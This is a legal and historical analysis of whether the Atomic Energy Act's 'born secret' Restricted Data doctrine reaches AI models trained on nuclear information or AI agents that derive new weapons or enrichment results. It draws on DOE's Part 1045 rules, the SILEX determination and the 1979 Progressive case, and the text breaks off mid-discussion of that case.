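# "Born Secret" Nuclear Information and AI Models: Does the Atomic Energy Act Make a Model Restricted Data?

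## What Restricted Data is and why it is called born secret

The Atomic Energy Act (the Act), which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, is the United States statute on nuclear materials and nuclear information. It created a category of information called Restricted Data (RD), which covers nearly everything about how nuclear weapons work, how to make the materials they need and how those materials yield energy. On the widest reading of the Act, such information is secret from the moment it exists, whether it was produced by a weapons laboratory or by a student using a public library. Lawyers and officials call this idea "born secret" or "born classified". It raises the question of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model that was trained on such information, or that can produce it, automatically becomes a government secret before any official has looked at it.

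The question is hard because Congress was legislating about documents and people. It settled who may see a report, what checks they must pass first and how they are punished for passing it on. A model is not a document that an official can stamp, or a person who can hold a security clearance or intend to harm the United States. The classification rules of the Department of Energy (DOE), which decides what is Restricted Data and what can safely be released, help a little. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the section of the Code of Federal Regulations usually called Part 1045, separates "information", meaning facts, data or knowledge, from "matter", meaning the physical or electronic thing that carries it. Strictly speaking, only information can be Restricted Data, and a file or a machine can at most contain or reveal it. Asking whether a model is Restricted Data therefore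 means asking whether it contains or reveals any.

### The definition in section 11(y)

Section 11(y) of the Act defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects. The first is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", which covers how armed forces would use a weapon as well as how engineers would build it. The second is "the production of special nuclear material", the statute's term for plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes that sustain a chain reaction. This includes enrichment technology, even when its owner only wants to sell reactor fuel. The third is the use of special nuclear material "in the production of energy", which on its face covers every ordinary nuclear power station.

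The definition has one exception, for data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act. The test for declassifying is whether publication would pose "undue risk to the common defense and security". Officials have used this power a great deal. DOE now presumes that basic science, general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are classified. These presumptions do not settle any particular case, but they explain why physics textbooks and reactor manuals circulate freely under a definition that would otherwise cover them.

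Most of the later trouble with section 11(y) comes from two omissions. First, the definition has no test of harm, so it covers trivial data on a listed subject as well as dangerous data. DOE has since added such a test by regulation, but only for new information. Second, the definition does not limit where the data comes from. It covers "all data" on those subjects, including data that the government does not own, did not pay for and has never seen.

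### How this differs from ordinary classified information

Most American secrets are classified under an executive order, which is an instruction from the President to the agencies. Information is not classified until an official with the right authority decides that its disclosure would damage national security and has it marked. President Carter's 1978 order also barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless it drew on classified information that the government had shared with the researcher, or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) discusses the order at some length.

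Unlike other classified information, Restricted Data does not need anyone to classify it. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, data that fits the definition is Restricted Data from its origin. The government needs only the power to take data out of the category. Suppose two engineers work in their own garages, one on a missile guidance system and the other on a new way to enrich uranium, and neither has ever held a government contract. Leaving aside patent secrecy law, the guidance engineer's notebook is not classified, but on the born-secret reading the enrichment engineer's notebook may already contain Restricted Data, and he may have no way to find out.

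Quist treats the doctrine as good law but notes two complications. Congress never described Restricted Data as "classified", though the Act implies that it is by providing for its declassification. The government also has not always applied the doctrine from the moment information was created. Under notices published in 1967 and 1972, researchers could work openly on most new methods of separating isotopes until a method showed reasonable potential for producing useful quantities, at which point the restrictions began.

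### The 1946 and 1954 Acts

In a study for the House committee, Richard Hewlett, then chief historian at DOE, traced the idea that nuclear information is secret by default to the Manhattan Project. Everything about that Army programme, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was secret, including its existence. When the war ended, every technical specification stayed secret, even the basic physical properties of the heavy elements.

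The bill that became the Act at first favoured openness. When Senator Brien McMahon introduced it in December 1945, its section on "Dissemination of Information" let basic science circulate freely and allowed the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission to restrict only related technical information. At the hearings, one witness told the senators that basic knowledge and practical know-how ran into one another in "indescribable confusion". Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, warned the committee that the Espionage Act left gaps. In April the committee dropped the distinction, renamed the section "Control of Information" and added Restricted Data, a step that the historian Alex Wellerstein calls draconian in *Liminal 1946* (2013), a timeline on his blog, Restricted Data. The House wanted even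 harsher terms, including the death penalty for wilful disclosure with intent to injure the country, and a motion to send the bill back to committee failed by nine votes. The bill became law on August 1, 1946.

According to Hewlett, the definition mostly described the existing situation. The government owned the laboratories, the factories and practically all the fissionable material in the country, so nearly all American data on these subjects came from a secret project, and nobody had to consider what would happen to data produced elsewhere.

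By 1953 private industry wanted to build reactors, and in 1954 Congress replaced the 1946 Act. The definition of Restricted Data barely changed. Congress added weapon "design" to manufacture and utilization, and changed "fissionable material" to "special nuclear material" to cover fusion fuel. The larger changes were to the rules for releasing and sharing the data. Under the 1946 Act the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. The 1954 Act changed the test to "undue risk", which let the Commission weigh benefits against dangers. It also let companies see Restricted Data if they accepted the Commission's security rules, and the Commission opened a permit program for them in 1955. Congress later split up the Commission, and DOE has held its power over Restricted Data since 1977.

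### Who read "all data" to include private work

The earliest official in Hewlett's history to suggest that the section covered private work is Attorney General Tom Clark, in a July 1947 letter to the Commission. Clark saw "considerable indication" that Congress meant to cover atomic development "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". But he wrote that applying the section to private activity had its difficulties, and that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission passed his letter to the responsible committee in Congress, which did nothing.

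For some years it made little practical difference whether the definition of Restricted Data covered privately generated information, since the companies that worked with Restricted Data did so under contracts or permits that bound them anyway. In 1960 several firms asked to develop gas centrifuges, machines for enriching uranium. Much of the recent progress on centrifuges had come from private companies in Western Europe. The Commission extended its permit rules to cover the firms whether or not they wanted government data. In July 1964 its staff drafted a new regulation, Part 26, which for the first time stated outright that the definition covered information generated by someone who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity".

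Wayne Barrett, a lawyer at the Department of Justice, doubted in 1965 that Congress had given the Commission the sweeping power behind Part 26, because he would have expected the statute to state such a drastic step plainly. When the Commission published the draft rule in 1967, the New York City Bar Association objected that the rule was unconstitutional and rested on fragile authority. The association wrote that data on atomic energy is "born secret", whereas data in every other area of national defense is "born free" until an agency acts. Its letter is the earliest use of "born secret" in Hewlett's study, though others may have used the phrase before. The association was describing a feature of the statute whose reach it disputed. In January 1969 the Commissioners, still unsure of their legal position, sent the legal questions to outside authorities again, and they never issued the rule.

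Wellerstein's remarks differ slightly on whether Congress intended any of this. On his blog, in Restricted Data's *About the blog*, he calls the words "all data" deliberately expansive, since Congress could have written "all data created by the government" and did not. But in his book on nuclear secrecy, as quoted in a Physics World review, he says only that the statute "was open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret. Cliffipedia's *Born secret*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, cites a 2022 essay in which he says "all data" came to be taken literally over the years. The two positions are consistent if the drafters chose broad words to keep the government's project secret and did not foresee how those words would affect a private inventor. The bar association similarly thought that private data was not an identified issue in 1946 or 1954, because private research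 of military importance began later.

However, Patterson told the senators at the hearings that one gap was that the Espionage Act did not stop anyone passing on military information "discovered or developed by private persons", so at least some of the people who wrote "all data" had heard privately developed information mentioned. On the other hand, the law professor Mary Cheh found in a 1980 article, which the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, that almost every reference to Restricted Data in the history of the 1954 Act treats it as something people obtain from the government. She concluded that the definition is broad enough to cover private information but that the rest of the Act suggests a narrower meaning. The fairest summary seems to be that the text allows the broad reading but Congress never clearly chose it.

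The government has nonetheless held to the doctrine. When it sued in 1979 to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, it argued that the author's own original work could be "classified at birth". Four scientists from Argonne National Laboratory who followed the dispute used the bar association's phrase as the title of their book, *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). DOE has since qualified the doctrine for private work. Under Part 1045, it classifies privately generated information only by a written determination signed by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy.

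### Levels, Formerly Restricted Data and clearances

Restricted Data is a category, and DOE assigns information within it one of three levels borrowed from the ordinary classification system. The level depends on the harm that disclosure could cause. Top Secret applies to exceptionally grave damage to national security, Secret to serious damage to national security, and Confidential to undue risk to the common defense and security. The Act does not mention levels for Restricted Data.

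Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It is data, mostly on the military use of nuclear weapons, that DOE and the Department of Defense have jointly removed from the Restricted Data category so that soldiers can handle it with military clearances. Some of it is sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reports a DOE official's 2010 statement that it includes design information on arming and fuzing. At that time the law provided no way to return such data to the Restricted Data category, but the U.S. Code now does.

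To see Restricted Data, a person needs both a clearance and a need to know. A Q clearance allows access to all levels, while the L clearance, introduced after the 1954 Act, was meant for Confidential atomic energy information. Quist points out that a private person without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

### What an AI model is, for this purpose

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, which means running enormous amounts of text through the program and gradually adjusting the numbers until it predicts the next word well. After training, a document remains in the model only through its effect on the weights, although models can sometimes reproduce passages word for word. When a user asks a question, the program uses the weights to generate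 an answer, called its output. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers, where they can filter answers or withdraw the model. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Developers cannot enforce filters on those copies or recall them. An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, which works through a long task in many steps without a person directing each one.

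### Four test cases

The legal answer depends heavily on where the nuclear information came from and who controlled it, so it helps to distinguish four situations.

In Case A, a developer who has never had access to classified information trains a model only on public text. The born-secret reading is at its most demanding here, because nobody has stolen information for the developer or leaked any to it. Public web pages in the training text may still contain Restricted Data, because under Part 1045 an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify the information it reveals.

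In case B, the training data included a leaked classified document. The developer may have known this, or an automated program may have collected the document along with billions of other files. Here the government can identify a particular secret of its own, and the dispute is over whether the trained model still contains it.

In Case C, cleared staff train a model on Restricted Data inside a government facility. Nobody doubts the government's authority over that data or the people handling it, and the private-information problem does not arise. The remaining questions are the legal status of the weights and the terms on which anyone could remove them from the facility.

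In case D, an AI agent works out something new about weapons or enrichment that was not in its training text. This case is the closest to that of the centrifuge companies of the 1960s, except that no human has had the idea. If the information is born secret, it is already secret while it is in a log file on a company's server, where it may stay for weeks before an employee reads it.

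## Whether private information is classified automatically or by a written decision

Under section 11(y) of the Act, data on weapons or enrichment becomes Restricted Data without anyone deciding it. Under Part 1045, the regulation DOE staff follow, officials classify information after applying a test of harm, and only two people may classify private work. No court has settled which of these governs a private developer's work before an official has reviewed it. If a company's model derives something new about enrichment, it is therefore unclear whether the company holds Restricted Data before that review.

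### How DOE classifies new information

Most nuclear information comes from government laboratories and their contractors. The Director of DOE's Office of Classification decides whether to classify that information, a decision known in the Code of Federal Regulations as an "initial determination". The Director may classify new information only if it falls within the definition of Restricted Data and its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security.

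To judge that risk, the Director weighs seven criteria. Four concern damage: whether publication would help someone defeat American weapons, help another country develop a nuclear weapon, help terrorists, or harm foreign relations. Two count towards release: the value of the information to public debate and economic growth, and any savings or goodwill it would bring to a government programme. The last is whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to an expert, that classifying it would make the classification system less credible. The Director cannot classify information if significant doubt remains about the need to do so.

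DOE presumes that new information within the definition is classified until the Director has made the determination, and people holding a document under review must protect it at least as Secret Restricted Data. The Director has 30 days to check whether existing guidance covers the document. If it does not, the Director must make a new determination and report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. Those deadlines apply when the official who manages Restricted Data at a government agency forwards a document, and a private company has no such official.

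Section 1045.75 forbids officials to classify information in order to hide violations of law, inefficiency or mistakes, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They also may not classify information that bears solely on the environment or on health and safety. The ban on restraining competition could matter in an industry with a few large rivals, since DOE could not lawfully classify one company's results to protect another's market. But a company would have trouble proving such a motive, because the reasons for the decision would probably be classified too.

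Officials start from two lists in section 1045.80, one of subjects presumed unclassified and one of subjects presumed classified. A model that teaches university physics or explains in outline what an enrichment plant does is fairly safe, because both subjects are on the unclassified list. A model that gives details of a critical step in producing nuclear material may not be. The lists cover existing information, and a new finding on a listed subject does not automatically have the same status.

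The presumption that new information is classified matters mostly for weapons and enrichment, subjects that DOE has not declassified. Read literally, it would also cover a new paper on reactor fuel, which falls within the statutory definition because it concerns the use of special nuclear material to produce energy. The author would have to protect the paper as classified until the Director ruled on it, but nobody applies the presumption that way. Under a separate provision, the Director decides whether new information in an already declassified subject "warrants classification", which only makes sense if the information starts out unclassified.

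### The separate rule for private work

Section 1045.45(a) makes the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Energy responsible for determining, in writing, "whether information privately generated by persons in the United States" without a government contract "is classified as RD". Under section 1045.90, DOE "may classify" privately generated information, and "[t]his may only be done in writing" by one of the same two officials, who cannot delegate the decision. After a determination, DOE must publish a notice in the Federal Register. The notice need not reveal any details, but it must protect both national security and the private party's interests.

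These provisions move the decision from the classification office to political appointees, who must sign it and tell the public that they have acted. This procedure is more demanding than the one for the government's own information. The test of harm in section 1045.70(a) also gives private work some protection, because it applies to all "new information". It is less clear whether the Secretary must also decline to classify when there is significant doubt, since that rule mentions only the Director. A court would probably find it strange if the government needed more certainty to classify its own laboratory's result than a private party's, but the text leaves room to argue that it does.

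The Secretary has no deadline, and the company has no right to a hearing before the decision. Only people with access to Restricted Data can file a formal challenge. Others can propose that DOE declassify the information, or write to the Director with a question about classification policy, which the Director tries to answer within 60 days. To ask whether a particular finding is classified, a company would have to describe the finding in its letter.

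The two provisions also differ slightly in scope. Section 1045.45(a) refers to "persons in the United States" but section 1045.90 does not, so it is uncertain which officials would decide about a result that a foreign company produced abroad. This question has more practical importance than it did in 2018, because cloud computing lets a company in California run an AI agent in a data centre in another country.

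Government involvement changes the procedure. The private rule covers only information that the government does not own, produce or control and that was not generated under a government contract. If an AI company uses the same agent for a private energy firm and for a federal agency, the same result could need the Secretary's signature in the first case but only the Director's determination in the second.

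### What changed between 1997 and 2018, and in July 2026

DOE first issued Part 1045 in 1997 and replaced it in 2018. The new version moved the rule on private information from section 1045.21 to section 1045.90, and in the preamble DOE described the change only as rewording for clarity (Department of Energy, 2018). By DOE's account, the policy on private work has not changed since 1997.

Other revisions affected private developers more. DOE added a definition of "initial determination" that presumes new information is classified until the Director decides. The preamble describes the definition as identifying a process and does not discuss the presumption. The 1997 rule had already required people to treat documents awaiting a decision as Confidential, and DOE raised that to Secret, reasoning that most Restricted Data is Secret. DOE also added a criterion on whether information would help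 terrorists. It stopped publishing an annual report on its exceptions to the presumptions, saying that only one person had requested the report since 1997.

DOE also rewrote the duty to submit documents for review. The old wording, as the preamble quotes it, applied to "any authorized holder who believes he or she has information which may be RD". DOE removed the reference to belief because it considered a holder's belief too unreliable. Under the current section 1045.125(b), "[a]ny person who generates or possesses" matter that potentially contains Restricted Data and intends to release it publicly must have DOE review it first. Read literally, this covers an AI company with no clearances and no government contracts. DOE received one relevant comment on the whole proposal, about the deadline for appeals under the Freedom of Information Act, so probably few private companies noticed.

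In early July 2026, the official online copy of the regulations carried a notice that Part 1045 had changed in the previous two weeks, but the notice did not describe the change. It probably referred to a rule that never took effect. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 29, 2026) would have added expiry dates to 28 parts of DOE's regulations, in response to an executive order telling energy agencies to let old rules lapse unless they justify keeping them. Twenty-one parts would have expired after one year. Part 1045 was one of seven that would have lasted five years, until July 13, 2031, because they help DOE protect its people, facilities, materials and information.

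DOE had promised to withdraw the rule if it received significant objections, and it withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). No official document connects this rule with the notice of a change, but the dates are consistent with a connection. On July 13 the table of contents still ended with section 1045.225, and no expiry provision had been added after it. By August 10 the notice was gone, and section 1045.45(a) in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* had the same wording as before. The text quoted above is therefore still the rule on private information.

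An identical proposal is still pending, so Part 1045 may still be given an expiry date. DOE applied the expiry dates only to regulations it believed it could lawfully allow to lapse, which suggests that it sees the written determination as its own policy choice rather than a requirement of the Act. If Part 1045 did lapse, the words "all data" would remain in the Act, but private developers would no longer be protected by the requirement that a senior official sign a decision.

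### Two readings of the written determination

A lawyer can defend two readings of what the Secretary's signature does. The first, which can be called the creation reading, is that the signature makes the information secret. The second, the recognition reading, is that the information was already secret and the signature confirms it. This second reading applies the born-secret doctrine to private work.

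The argument for the recognition reading goes as follows.

1. Section 11(y) makes "all data" on the three subjects Restricted Data, with no exception for private data or for data that nobody has reviewed.
2. The definition itself puts data into the category, and only DOE's power under section 142 takes it out.
3. DOE cannot shrink a statutory category by writing a procedure, and Part 1045 in any case repeats the statutory definition almost word for word.
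4. Part 1045 presumes that new information within the definition is classified until an official decides otherwise.
5. The Secretary's task under section 1045.45(a) is to determine whether private information "is classified", which is a question about a status it already has.

The creation reading starts from the regulation's other definitions.

1. In Part 1045, "classification" means the act or process by which someone determines that information requires protection, and "classified information" means information that someone has determined to be Restricted Data.
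2. New information cannot be classified unless its release would be expected to cause undue risk, and somebody has to judge whether it would.
3. For private information, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can make the decision, and only in writing.
4. An act that can be done only in writing has not been done while there is no writing.

On the recognition reading, a developer that has heard nothing from DOE may already have Restricted Data on its servers. If so, its engineers, who have no clearances, have no right to see what they produced, and an email about it to a colleague abroad may already have been an unlawful disclosure, depending on what the sender knew and intended. A later determination would only confirm that the information had been Restricted Data all along. On the creation reading, the company may keep, discuss and sell the result until the Secretary signs a determination,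 and its obligations to protect the information begin then.

The recognition reading puts people under restrictions they cannot discover, since the guides to what is classified are often classified themselves. The creation reading gives a careless or hostile company time to spread a dangerous design, and the government may learn of the design only when it is too late for a written decision to help.

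### Which reading the text supports

The presumption in the definition of "initial determination" looks like the strongest regulatory evidence for the recognition reading, but it fits private information badly. It lasts until the Director of the Office of Classification makes a determination, and the Director has no authority to make one for private information, so on its literal terms a presumption covering private work could never end in the ordinary way. The more natural reading is that DOE wrote it for information inside the government's system, where the Director does decide. But section 1045.10 applies this part of the regulation to "any person" who generates information with the potential to be Restricted Data, so DOE could reply that nothing in the text limits the presumption to its own staff.

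Several smaller details support the creation reading. Under section 1045.135, the Director first checks whether information is "already classified" under existing guidance and, if it is not, follows the procedure for "initially classifying" it. That wording implies that some information within the definition is not yet classified. The notice in the Federal Register also makes more sense if the information's status changes on the day of the decision. The phrase "whether information ... is classified" in section 1045.45(a) is evidence against the creation reading, but only weak evidence, because people often use "determine whether" for decisions that change a status, as when a committee determines whether an applicant is admitted.

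The regulation alone better supports the creation reading, but the Act uses the word "declassify" without providing a corresponding procedure for classifying. Defenders of the creation reading therefore have to explain where the Secretary gets the power to create Restricted Data out of private information that was not already Restricted Data. In section 1045.90, DOE says it acts "[u]nder the AEA", and the only provision that could bring private information within the Act is the definition in section 11(y). But if that definition covers the information on the day the Secretary signs, it seems to have covered it earlier too.

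DOE's general power to release data does not seem to let it leave private information alone until the Secretary acts. Section 142 lets DOE release data that it has determined can be published without undue risk. DOE has never made that determination about all private nuclear research, and it is hard to see how it could for designs it has not seen.

The two readings conflict less if Restricted Data and classified information are separate things. Information can then meet the Act's definition of Restricted Data as soon as it exists, even though under DOE's regulation it is not classified until the Secretary signs. That fits both the Act and the regulation fairly well, but it is only limited help to a developer, because the Act's controls apply to Restricted Data and most of them do not mention classification. A developer could still argue that the government must follow its own regulations,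 and that it cannot treat information as secret before the only officials who may classify it have done so. Courts do generally hold agencies to their rules. But they also now interpret statutes for themselves, since the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A judge who thought "all data" was clear would therefore not have to adopt DOE's narrower practice.

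A developer that acts before any determination thus has a good argument that its information is not classified, but a weaker one that it is not Restricted Data.

### How the government has treated private research

The government has asserted authority over private nuclear work several times, mostly without a formal decision to classify it. The centrifuge companies of the 1960s accepted the Atomic Energy Commission's permit rules, so no court considered what the law would have required of a company that refused. The notices of 1967 and 1972 let researchers work openly on new separation methods until they showed promise. This does not fit very well with the recognition reading, under which every such idea is Restricted Data from its origin and a method's later promise should make no difference. A defender of the doctrine can answer that the Commission was using its power to release early work,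 which is consistent with the notices.

In 1969, KMS Industries, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wanted to use lasers to produce fusion energy with private money. It later pursued the work through a subsidiary, KMS Fusion. The Commission said the work involved Restricted Data and delayed it. In 1971 it let the company proceed under a contract that gave it no federal money but required it to follow the Commission's classification rules. KMS is often cited as an example of the government classifying private research, but the work was not clearly private. Keith Brueckner, the physicist behind the project, had been a consultant to the Commission, so officials could suspect that some of his ideas had grown out of government secrets. The contract also meant the work was no longer purely private, so both sides avoided a ruling on whether a purely private idea could be born secret.

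DOE used the written procedure in June 2001, when it announced in the Federal Register that it had classified certain privately generated information about SILEX, a process that uses lasers to enrich uranium. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing the process for years, and USEC, a recently privatised American enrichment company, was paying for much of the work. On the recognition reading, at least some of that work had been Restricted Data throughout, but DOE announced a decision to classify it rather than reminding the companies of duties they already had. There is no public record of a prosecution over the earlier work, but this is weak evidence about the law, since governments often decline to punish people they want to cooperate with.

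The government had restricted private nuclear research before the 2001 notice, including work by the centrifuge companies and KMS. The notice appears to be the first formal determination under the procedure that DOE adopted in 1997, and it is usually described as the only known one. That description is more credible than most such claims because DOE has to publish a notice whenever it makes a determination. However, a notice can be vague enough to escape attention, and DOE may have settled other cases by persuading a company to accept a contract or permit.

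SILEX also differs from the work of an AI agent in ways that made DOE's decision easy. It involved one process and a few companies, which already dealt with both governments and wanted a licence to use the technology. DOE's 2018 preamble suggests that DOE still had this kind of company in mind. The preamble described the number of private entities with access to Restricted Data as very small, and mentioned only companies holding access permits and those whose operations involve isotope separation.

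### Case D on both readings

Suppose a private company in the United States runs an AI agent on a customer's engineering problem, with no government money or data, and the agent works out a new and useful detail of an enrichment process that DOE would want to classify. The dates below are invented.

| Date | What happens | Creation reading | Recognition reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The agent writes the result to a log | Not classified | Restricted Data |
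| March 20 | An engineer reads the log | Not classified | Restricted Data, seen by someone without a clearance |
| April 5 | The company writes to DOE | Not classified | Restricted Data, possibly sent by insecure means |
| July 1 | The Secretary signs a determination | Classified from this day | DOE confirms the existing status |
| July 8 | The Federal Register notice appears | No further change | No further change |

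On the recognition reading, the result becomes secret on March 1, even if nobody knows about it. Secrecy is a property of the information, just as a painting can be stolen property while it hangs on an innocent buyer's wall. What the company knew affects whether anyone has committed a crime, but not the status of the log. On the creation reading, the result becomes secret on July 1, and the official who signs must know what the information is. The engineer's discovery on March 20 does not by itself change the result's status on either reading, but until then nobody is in a position to tell DOE.

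Part 1045 does not require the company to report its result, but section 151 of the Act may. That section requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material to describe it to the government within 180 days of first having reason to believe it is useful, unless they file a patent application in that time. Congress wrote this for inventors who know what they have invented. If nobody has read the log, the company can argue that it had no reason to believe the result was useful. That argument is much weaker if its monitoring software flagged the conversation on March 2, so a company that monitors its agents closely may take on legal duties sooner than one that does not.

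On either reading, a company that plans to publish the result must first submit it to DOE for review, because the requirement covers matter that "potentially contains" Restricted Data. The requirement has little force against a company without clearances or contracts, since violating it is grounds only for administrative sanctions.

The agent might also rediscover something the government already knows. DOE classifies facts as well as documents, so a fact that it classified in a weapons laboratory in 1975 is arguably already classified when the agent works it out, and no new decision is needed. A lawyer for the company would answer that the company generated its version privately, and that the rule for private information would protect almost nobody if it stopped applying whenever a laboratory had found the same thing first. The regulation does not address this question, and the company could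 not settle it by asking, because an official could hardly say that a result was already classified without revealing that the government had it and that it was correct.

Whether a person or an AI agent generated the information probably matters less than one might expect. Engineers have used computers to generate nuclear data since the 1940s, and nobody supposes that a calculation has no author because a machine did the arithmetic. One could still argue that an agent's output falls outside the private rule, because section 1045.45(a) refers to information generated by "persons", and the definition of a person includes companies and other entities but not software. The ordinary rule would then apply, under which the Director decides and there is a presumption of classification. If the output does have an author, the company that runs the agent is the natural candidate, but its customer, who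 set the task and owns the answer, also has a claim, and the regulation provides no way to choose between them.

AI does change the number of cases. Agents can produce many candidate results in a day, but neither the Secretary nor the Deputy Secretary can delegate the decision, and DOE is known to have used the procedure only once. The Secretary might try to cover a whole topic with one determination, as DOE did when it classified information about the SILEX process rather than a single document. Such a determination probably could not also cover results that no agent has yet produced, because section 1045.90 deals with information that "is privately generated", and the Secretary would be classifying something that did not exist.

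## The Progressive case of 1979

In March 1979 a federal judge ordered The Progressive, a small political magazine, not to print an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance, and the government did not sue him for stealing anything. The order is the only reasoned court decision that supports treating a private person's own work as Restricted Data. It kept the article out of print for about six months, and no higher court ruled on whether it was right. It is also the nearest thing to a precedent for Case A, because Morland started from unclassified material, like a developer who trains a model only on public text.

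### Morland's research

The Progressive, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sold about 40,000 copies. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Sam Day, asked Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons programme. *Born Secret*, by DeVolpi and three other Argonne scientists, reports that Day wanted to dispel the mystique around the bomb because he thought it kept the public out of decisions about the arms race.

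Morland was a freelance writer and former Air Force captain who had taken a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing DOE officials, usually after telling them who he was and what he was working on. In October 1978, Representative Ronald Dellums sent DOE some questions about plutonium production on Morland's behalf, and DOE classified the questions. Nobody has shown that anyone Morland interviewed told him a secret, but someone may have let one slip, so his sources were less clearly public than those of a project done in a library.

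Early in 1979 Day sent drafts to outside reviewers, including the four Argonne scientists. They found serious technical errors and none of the quantities a weapons designer would need. A couple of the ideas were new to them, but they thought any qualified research group would reach the same ones. They advised Day to revise the article heavily, since Morland could make his case against secrecy with much less detail. Most of them thought publication would do no harm, but one, George Stanford, warned Day that the article might prompt weapons research that nobody would otherwise have begun.

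Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, through a graduate student. Rathjens telephoned the magazine and urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, he sent his copy to DOE and told the editors he had done so.

### DOE's response and the lawsuit

The editors then sent DOE the final version themselves. According to Judge Robert Warren's findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), it arrived on February 27 with a letter from Day asking officials to check its technical accuracy. John Griffin, the Director of Classification, and Duane Sewell, the Assistant Secretary for Defense Programs, reviewed the article and decided that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data.

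On March 1 DOE's general counsel, Lynn Coleman, telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. Sewell met them the next day, said DOE objected only to the classified portions, and offered to help rewrite those so the rest could appear. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued on March 8.

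In 1979 DOE had nothing like its present rule on private information, so a review by Griffin and Sewell was enough for its purposes. Today DOE would need a written determination, unless it held that Morland had merely rediscovered something it had already classified. Warren's findings fit that view fairly well. He wrote that the Restricted Data in the article "has not been declassified and remains classified", which implies that it was secret before Griffin and Sewell read it.

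The only federal judge in Madison, James Doyle, disqualified himself because he was a friend of the magazine, and the case went to Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9 Warren issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that keeps things as they are until a court can hear both sides. He remarked that he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. The next day the Secretary of Energy, James Schlesinger, called editors at four large newspapers to reassure them and discourage anyone from printing the article elsewhere. When one editor asked whether he was worried about the precedent or the article itself, he answered, according to DeVolpi and colleagues, "Both. Either would be sufficient."

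On March 26, Warren heard the government's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until a full trial. He relied on sworn written statements and did not let either side cross-examine the other's experts. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that he appoint a panel of independent experts, but he thought a panel would only add to the conflicting opinions. Many of the important statements were secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained Q clearances to read them but could not discuss them with their clients. Morland and the editors had refused clearances, which would have required them to sign secrecy agreements, so they could not attend the closed hearings and never saw much of the case against them.

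### What each side argued

The government's case rested on the born-secret reading. James Goodale, a lawyer who was then an executive at the New York Times Company, quoted the government's briefs in *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a newspaper column published three days before the hearing. According to the briefs, Congress wanted to keep sensitive information from spreading before officials could "assess its importance and take appropriate classification action". That purpose justifies only making an author wait for a decision, but the government wanted to permanently block publication of the technical portions of Morland's article.

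The government also called the doctrine unsurprising, because Congress had made the production of fissionable materials a government monopoly in 1946. That monopoly is weak support for applying the doctrine to a journalist in 1979, long after the 1954 Act had opened the nuclear field to private industry.

The other dispute was whether the article contained a secret at all. Morland and the magazine said he had only gathered information already available to any diligent person, and that other countries had it or could get it. Their lawyers filed a statement by Theodore Postol, one of the four Argonne scientists, that a competent physicist could derive the article's contents from a published encyclopedia entry. The government admitted that some of the information was public but said the article also had a core that nobody had published. It said the danger lay in "the exposition of certain concepts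 never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". By this argument, an article can reveal a secret even if most of its parts are already in print, as long as nobody has correctly combined them before.

The government supported its case with statements from the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics who had worked on the bomb. Bethe said that the article's design ideas did not appear in the public literature and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew them. Ray Kidder, a weapons designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, disputed the government's technical claims. His evidence mattered because, unlike Morland's other experts, he had evaluated hydrogen bomb designs professionally.

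The magazine argued that the injunction would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. It added that the country was not at war and that the harm the government predicted was conjecture. The government said that the article would substantially increase the risk that more countries would obtain hydrogen bombs, or obtain them sooner, but it did not claim that publication would lead to disaster immediately or inevitably.

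### Why Warren granted the injunction

Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the weapon that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that scattered sources already contained some of the information, but said the article was more comprehensive and accurate than anything in print. He gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to ask the right questions and recognise what was relevant. As an example, he cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who estimated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in Life magazine that most of its readers had seen without learning anything of the kind.

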